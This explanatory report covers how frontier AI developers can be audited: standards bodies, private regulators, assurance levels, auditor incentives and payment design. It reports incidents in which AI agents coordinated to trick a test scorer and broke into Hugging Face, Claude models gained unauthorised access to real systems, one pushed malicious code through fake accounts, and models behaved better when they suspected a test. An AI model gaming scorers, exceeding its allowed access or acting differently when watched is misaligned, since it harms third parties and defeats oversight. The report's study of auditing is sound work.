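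The main US body has changed its name and purpose more than once. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, whose page on CAISSI describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. CAISSI helps companies develop voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements. It is also charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is hard to reconcile with writing strict rules for the same companies.

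NIST has also tried to speed up formal standard-setting by writing "zero drafts", thorough proposals that it prepares with outside advice and submits to a standards body, which can still change them. One of the first two concerns the testing and evaluation of AI, an area that needs standards. Early in 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

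The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, agrees that prescribed standards for outside assessments do not yet exist, so its report on these assessments describes its members' practices. The Forum acknowledges that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare.

### The case for private rule-makers

Hadfield and Clark argue that neither governments nor standards bodies are equipped to set AI standards by themselves. Governments can demand that AI be safe or fair, but they struggle to turn that demand into requirements an engineer could follow, which Hadfield and Clark call a "technical deficit". Leaving the details to standards bodies creates a "democratic deficit", because private experts then make choices that belong to the public.

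In their regulatory market, government would set the outcomes and licensed private regulators would choose the methods. To guard against biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack its models and find their weaknesses. An expert group within the licensing agency would judge whether the methods of each company applying for a license give enough confidence in the outcome. The group would keep re-examining licensed companies and could add more precise requirements as knowledge improved.

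Developers could choose between private regulators on cost and efficiency. In theory the regulators could not compete by lowering safety, because each would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. Whether competition would make them lenient in practice depends heavily on who hires and pays them. Hadfield and Clark hope above all that the market would attract investment in new ways of regulating. A private regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might continuously analyse data from the vehicles to spot dangerous behaviour before it causes accidents.

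The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a similar plan called "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's plan into model legislation. Under it, government would license private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether developers control their risks adequately. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also use IVOs and would require the largest developers to hire them.

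Unlike Hadfield and Clark, Fathom would make verification voluntary. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, companies that pass earn a seal of approval and perhaps some legal protection. Fathom argues that direct regulation is too static for such a fast-changing technology, and that lawmakers without technical knowledge could write rules that are heavy-handed and ineffective. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have to update their criteria regularly. A *Washington Examiner* article by a member of Fathom compares the IVOs' work to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its commitments.

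The case for private regulators based on their expertise is weakest for catastrophic risks. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need enough technical knowledge to evaluate these regulators. For self-driving cars, it could do so largely by comparing accident rates. For biological weapons there are no similar rates to compare, so officials would have to judge whether each regulator's tests were any good, which takes much of the same expertise as writing them.

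### The case for a public agency

A public agency can use information that private bodies lack. Some of the most relevant knowledge about weapons is secret, and CAISI can draw on the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for risks in classified areas.

Public bodies are not always slower than private ones at writing technical rules. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and its national standards administration had turned them into numerical tests by 2024. CEN and CENELEC, which are private, needed more than three years to publish their first standard for the AI Act. The comparison is rough, because a refusal test is simpler than a full set of product standards, and the Chinese government has far more power over companies.

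An agency's main drawback is that its work can depend on who wins the next election. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to develop benchmarks for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A standard that Congress had written into law would have been harder to remove.

Private standards bodies are vulnerable to industry influence. Hadfield and Clark point out that most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and that large companies can afford to send full-time staff while small firms and public interest groups often cannot. Outsiders may also struggle to read the published standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that European standards must be freely available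 if they give companies a way to comply with EU law.

The work in progress is also hard to follow. According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts went out for public comment, people could get a clear picture of the EU's AI standards only through insider access to committee meetings or fragments of the minutes. The European Ombudsman reports that a complainant had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the diversity of its experts before filing the complaint.

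Consensus can weaken a standard even if nobody intends it to. If every major participant must accept the standard, it can be no stricter than the most reluctant participant will allow. Process requirements are easier to agree on than limits, because each company can decide what its own process involves. This may be one reason so many existing AI standards concern management procedures.

Licensing private regulators would not remove the danger of capture. Bova and colleagues ask whether AI companies would buy the start-ups that entered the regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark suggest that government promote competition among regulators, perhaps by limiting each one's market share, but there are so few frontier developers that the market might not support many regulators.

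The democratic objection is stronger for some choices than others. Hadfield and Clark note that a private body, the Franklin Institute, developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, and say few people would object to this, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Nearly everyone also agrees that AI should not help terrorists make weapons. But a model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses would be useless to many vaccine researchers. The public, rather than the engineers who write the test, should decide how much help researchers should give up for a given gain in safety.

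A sensible division of work would have a public authority decide the acceptable level of risk, the baseline and the minimum every developer must do, while private specialists write and update most of the tests. The authority would need its own experts to reject weak tests and write those that depend on secret information. The EU already does part of this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each private standard accurately reflects the AI Act before giving it legal effect.

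Neither side has much evidence yet about whose standards make AI safer. A report published by NIST offers only a "possible approach" to finding out whether an AI standard achieves its goals. But waiting for that evidence is risky. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if formal standard-setting remains slow, the largest companies' practices will become the standard by default. It compares this to the early internet, where a fast, open process for writing technical rules outpaced a more rigid official one.

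## How can an outsider check a developer, and how sure can it be?

Most of the conduct an AI safety standard governs takes place inside the developer, so a checker needs the developer's cooperation to see it. How sure the checker can be depends largely on how much it sees. The audit design by Brundage and colleagues sets out the steps of a check and grades how much confidence different checks can give.

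### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that it releases no model, even to its own staff, until its safety team has tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and approved the results. The auditor and the developer first sign a contract that sets out which claims and systems the audit covers, what it excludes and which standard applies. Ideally, the auditor also writes down its tests and pass marks before it sees any results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope lets a company meet the wording of a promise but not its purpose.

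The auditor then gets access to models, documents and staff, and enough computing power to run its own tests. To check the cyberattack claim, it would also need a version of the model without safeguards, so that it could test what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

The auditor then tests the model by giving it private tasks, having a red team look for weaknesses that no checklist covers, and repeating some of the developer's tests to see whether the results match. The auditor should also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

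The auditor reads release checklists, approval decisions, incident reports and records of computing power, but usually has to sample them. Suppose the developer approved 200 model versions in a year and broke its own rule by approving five of them after launch. An auditor who checks 20 approvals at random has only a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Interviews can improve the odds, because an engineer may remember which approvals were late.

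Before the auditor reaches a verdict, the developer can correct factual errors and respond to the draft findings. If the developer has withheld records without good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do. The final report states the audit's scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning. The developer's board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

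A notified body may leave a toy's certificate unreviewed for up to five years, but a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days. A report on an AI system should therefore name the model version, safeguard settings and uses that the finding depends on, and the finding should lapse if any of them changes materially. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring the parts that change fastest.

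There is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change. If every adjustment to a filter cancelled a certificate, no developer would hold one for long, but if only a new model cancelled it, a developer could switch off a safeguard and stay certified.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. Each level keeps the auditor's access from the one before and adds more. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates in the last column are the paper's forecasts from January 2026.

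| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Can run several versions of a model, read its written reasoning and switch off some safeguards; sees a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
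| AAL-3, high | All models including their weights, training data, any record or relevant employee, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, short-notice visits | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

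The dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon. When the paper came out, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels measure confidence in a finding, not how safe the developer is. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

Audits at the lower levels can catch mistakes but may miss lies, which the upper levels are meant to catch. An AAL-1 auditor would probably notice that a model readily writes working attack code, but would probably miss a second model that the company never mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, so it can find careless work or cherry-picked test results. It could still miss a secret training run, which an AAL-3 auditor would look for by accounting for the company's computing power.

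The main difficulty at the upper levels is making sure nothing is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a one-line change could disable a safety feature.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Meeting these levels would improve on self-assessment, but it may not be enough to calm a race, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not deceiving it, and a suspicious rival would doubt that assumption.

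### Why an audit of one model can mislead

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

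A finding about one model can mislead in other ways too. A developer may give the model a new tool or relax a filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a larger system that chains many steps. A developer may guard its public service well but leave the servers that store the weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

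### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Companies in other industries share secrets with outsiders under strict conditions. When one firm considers buying another, for example, a "clean team" may study confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose similar methods for AI audits. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, on monitored devices and under a confidentiality agreement. Different auditors could examine different parts of the company so that none learns everything.

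The auditor also has to keep secrets from the developer, above all its test questions, so it needs a way to run tests that the developer cannot watch. One technical option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that can hide the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

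These methods make secrecy a weak excuse for refusing all access, but they don't remove the risk of leaks. Each additional person who can read the weights is someone a spy could recruit. An auditor that works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another.

### Who checks frontier developers today

In a survey of the field as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. Developers took part voluntarily, under private contracts, and could influence when a test took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Companies also often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them.

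A handful of organisations get deeper or earlier access. UK AISI, set up by the British government in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. METR is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape human control. Apollo Research specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named all four, along with Pattern Labs, as outside testers of its models.

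Outside tests have led developers to change their products. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the US centre had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of the model because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic continued training the model before releasing it.

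An outside request for records can also expose gaps in a company's own search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

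Evaluators can cause accidents themselves. All four of those incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In UK AISI's own tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Accreditation for AI auditors should therefore cover the security of their laboratories as well as their expertise.

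Common rules for evaluators are only starting to appear. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has issued a first standard, AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on their access and publication, protects their freedom to choose methods, and bars payment that depends on the results. The standard governs evaluators' conduct, so an evaluator could comply fully while testing a model against a weak safety rule.

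OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on designing tests. OpenAI writes that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a user would prompt a chatbot. Such tests reveal little about an agent that can work for hours with software tools. The advice is useful, but it comes from a company that the evaluators are supposed to judge.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines a narrower kind of check, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The paper sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, and warns that reviews could create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation. Reviews could begin before anyone agrees on a common standard, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

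### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a good test of what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how the company planned to prevent another.

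The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The evidence improved because the investigators questioned it. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by keyword. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

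In other respects they depended on OpenAI. They could not run the main model or search the company's systems themselves, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read. If the transcripts averaged a million words, one person reading full time would need about 40 years. They therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that these agents made errors and that it cannot rule out that they lied. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

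OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided free computing. METR admits that awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

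### Models that suspect a test

Even when auditors have perfect access, an AI model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, a problem that auditors of toys and accounts don't have. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

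A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during the company's own tests and found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

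*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

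Experts who have studied the same incident can still disagree about what a good result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up to the UK AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

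A test can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and has a test that catches such a model 90% of the time and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2%. Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches it only 9% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. In the two-firm race with a 50% risk of disaster, deterring unsafe development required a detection rate above one third, far higher than this test alone would provide.

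More realistic tests would help, but they can be less safe. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. Cutting off the internet protects people outside the test, but it may make the test easier for the agents to recognise.

Auditors can look for evidence that is harder for a model to fake by reading its internal activity, comparing its behaviour with and without hints that it is being tested, and studying records of real use. Some of these methods may be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

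### What a certificate can claim

Test awareness weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that writes working attack code for an auditor has that ability, whether or not it detected the test, but a model that writes none may either lack the ability or be withholding it.

Certificates are more reliable when they concern people, records and computer systems, because they don't depend on whether a model behaved naturally when tested. An auditor could certify that the approvals it sampled for certain model versions followed the developer's rules, that only the listed staff and programs could read the weights on a given date, or that an outside team failed to copy a dummy file out of the developer's systems in 30 days.

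An auditor could also certify that a model passed specified tests, provided the certificate includes how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The auditor could not credibly certify that the model is safe or will behave in use as it did in the tests. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, the auditor also could not rule out that the developer had hidden something.

Customers may still read a certificate as a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. An AI certificate would be harder to misread if its first page stated the assurance level, the model versions covered, what the auditor accepted without checking, and which changes would invalidate the certificate.

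## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and does it bias the verdict?

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits can replace it. Most audit markets are auditee-pays, meaning that the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can respond to a strict verdict by hiring someone more lenient next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited company hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. Sometimes the company's own employees do the checking, as when American aviation regulators let Boeing staff certify parts of its aircraft.

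According to AI Frontiers, the leading proposals for private oversight of AI would typically let developers select and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them. This gives IVOs a financial reason to pass their clients, and the small number of frontier developers makes that reason stronger. An auditor with five clients that each pay $1 million a year risks losing a fifth of its income when it fails one of them, and more if the other four leave in response.

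### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that this conflict matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

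Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other 240 kept the old arrangement. The reform had four parts:

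- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more than the others.

To test how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants still using it. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. About 73% of them fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

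Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings, and the reform cut that rate by 80%. If auditors invented no violations, these figures imply that they reported about 35% of real violations under the old system and about 86% under the new one. The danger of an AI system is much harder to measure than pollution, but the difference shows how much an auditor's incentives can change the share of violations it reports.

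Some audit firms served both groups of plants at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the reform than at the others, so the reform did not work by bringing in more honest people. This also counts against the view in psychology that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot be impartial. Better incentives greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

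Plants responded to the more accurate audits by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance.

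Mainly the worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Honest audits would likewise give AI developers little reason to fix lesser violations if the regulator ignored all but the most serious ones.

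The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant.

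### Car tests and bond ratings

Regulatory markets rely on competition to improve the work of private checkers. Evidence from car inspections in New York suggests that competition can also make checkers more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

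This was an observational study of existing facilities, so other differences between busy and quiet areas might explain part of the pattern. But facilities did lose customers after failing them, which makes the suspected mechanism more believable. Leniency was also illegal, so a ban alone was not enough to stop it. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially corrupting where rules restrict price competition, because checkers then have to attract customers in other ways. A government that fixed the fee for AI audits but let developers choose the auditor could therefore make the problem worse.

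The evidence from bond ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, is more ambiguous. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that two agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, gave the same bonds. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds for which S&P had a greater conflict of interest, namely those likely to bring higher fees or those of lower quality.

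Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because it had better information. Both explanations could be partly right. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison in which the gap between an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

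The dispute matters for AI because a developer may show more to an auditor it has hired than to one chosen by someone else. If developers no longer chose their auditors, they could become less open unless the law also gave auditors a right of access.

### Enron and the auditor of auditors

The United States reformed financial auditing but still had companies pay their own auditors. Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it far more than the audit fee.

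Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want to imitate for AI. The law also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

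Some evidence suggests that supervision helped anyway. Several foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might fail. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat finding that auditors are more careful when someone may check their work.

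### How to pay a private regulator

A government that funds AI audits must decide what to pay for. Bova and colleagues show that rewarding auditors for each violation they find can destroy the market the payments are meant to support.

The model adds a private regulator to the two-firm race. The regulator can be thorough, which costs more, or lax. Developers see which it is before they decide how careful to be. The government can offer the regulator a bounty, paid only when it catches an unsafe developer, or a vigilant payment, made by default but taken back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct.

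Suppose that being thorough costs 1 unit more than being lax and that the payment is 1.2 units. A thorough regulator catches each unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a lax one catches nobody. The regulator's profits are then:

| How developers behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
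| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes developers whom good oversight can deter. Under a bounty, a thorough regulator deters them, catches no violations, and loses its whole investment. Regulators then learn to be lax, and developers go back to cutting corners. A bigger bounty doesn't help with these developers, because a regulator that deters every violation never collects it.

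Bounties also have practical drawbacks. They give regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, and they alienate safety staff inside companies who might otherwise cooperate. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the best ratings, and so the most future work, to regulators that expose the most misconduct.

A vigilant payment rewards a regulator for deterring misconduct. If developers behave well under a thorough regulator but not under a lax one, the thorough regulator keeps its payment and the lax one loses it. If the lax regulator never catches anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough for regulators to find it worthwhile.

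The table also shows two weaknesses in this scheme. If developers are always safe, a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe conduct can return. If developers are always unsafe, a thorough regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time, and it earns less than a lax one. With these numbers, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units for a thorough regulator to earn more in that case.

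### What vigilant payments demand of government

The model assumes that the government always finds out when the regulator misses something, and can then take back the payment. If the government instead discovers each miss with probability *d*, a lax regulator keeps its payment *g* with probability 1 − *d*. Taking the extra cost of being thorough as 1 unit, the regulator does better by being thorough only if *g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *d*), or *g* > 1/*d*. A payment of 1.2 units therefore works only if the government discovers more than about 83% of misses. If it discovers 20%, the payment must be more than five times the extra cost of being thorough. Fines or the loss of a licence would lower the payment needed.

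The government needs its own access to developers and enough skill to catch an auditor's mistakes. It must also offer auditors more than developers do. Bova and colleagues expect that if the market sets the fees, AI companies will pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably.

In the model, a government that regulated developers itself, with the same detection rate, would deter more unsafe conduct than the private market does. The private market still does better overall because thorough regulators leave when oversight has little effect on developers, which avoids slowing low-risk work. That advantage shrinks if a disaster would mostly harm bystanders, because the harm from excessive caution is then small by comparison. For catastrophic risks, the case for private regulators depends on whether they would detect danger better than a public agency, which the model is not meant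 to show.

### Evaluators who take no fee

Several AI evaluators take no money from developers, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but they can still depend on the industry in other ways. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard for evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of them have grown on donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to the AI industry, and that staff move between evaluators, funders and developers. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

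His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. It also can't prevent a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators, who may lose that access if they write a harsh report.

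Bak-Coleman shows where bias could enter, but not that it changed a verdict. But METR's account of drafting its OpenAI report showed that the worry about future access is real. Stricter disclosure rules would help with donors and job offers, but not with access.

### Which remedies fit AI?

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor | There may be too few qualified auditors |
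| Pooled levy | Fees come from a common fund | Developers can still shop if they choose the auditor |
| Rotation | Long relationships end | Auditors still want to please future clients |
| Re-checks | A second team can expose a false report | Someone must judge which team was right |
| Auditor of auditors | A supervisor can inspect, fine or expel auditors | The industry may capture the supervisor |
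| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Its losses stop at the policy limit |

These remedies work better together. A central fund does little if developers choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Higher fees without re-checks may simply add to the auditor's profit or go back to the client as a kickback. Rotation looks weakest by itself, since Gujarat's three-year limit was in force the whole time auditors were inventing readings.

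Assigning auditors at random is harder for AI developers than for factories, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A public body could keep a list of licensed auditors, exclude those with ties to a given developer, and assign one of the rest to that developer for three years.

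Money should be a smaller obstacle. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, auditing ten developers would take a levy of $50 million a year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a common fund, partly because many assessment organisations are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. Whoever controls the fund would have the power over auditors that developers have now, so its board would also need to be independent of developers.

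AI audits are easier to re-check than factory audits in one respect, because a developer can store a model so that a second team tests exactly the same version, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But it is harder to tell which team was right. The engineers in Gujarat measured known chemicals with standard equipment, while two competent teams might disagree about how much a model would help someone make a virus. Paying auditors to match the second team could teach them to guess its opinion. Re-checks and accuracy pay are better suited to questions with clear answers, such as whether a safety team approved a model before its release.

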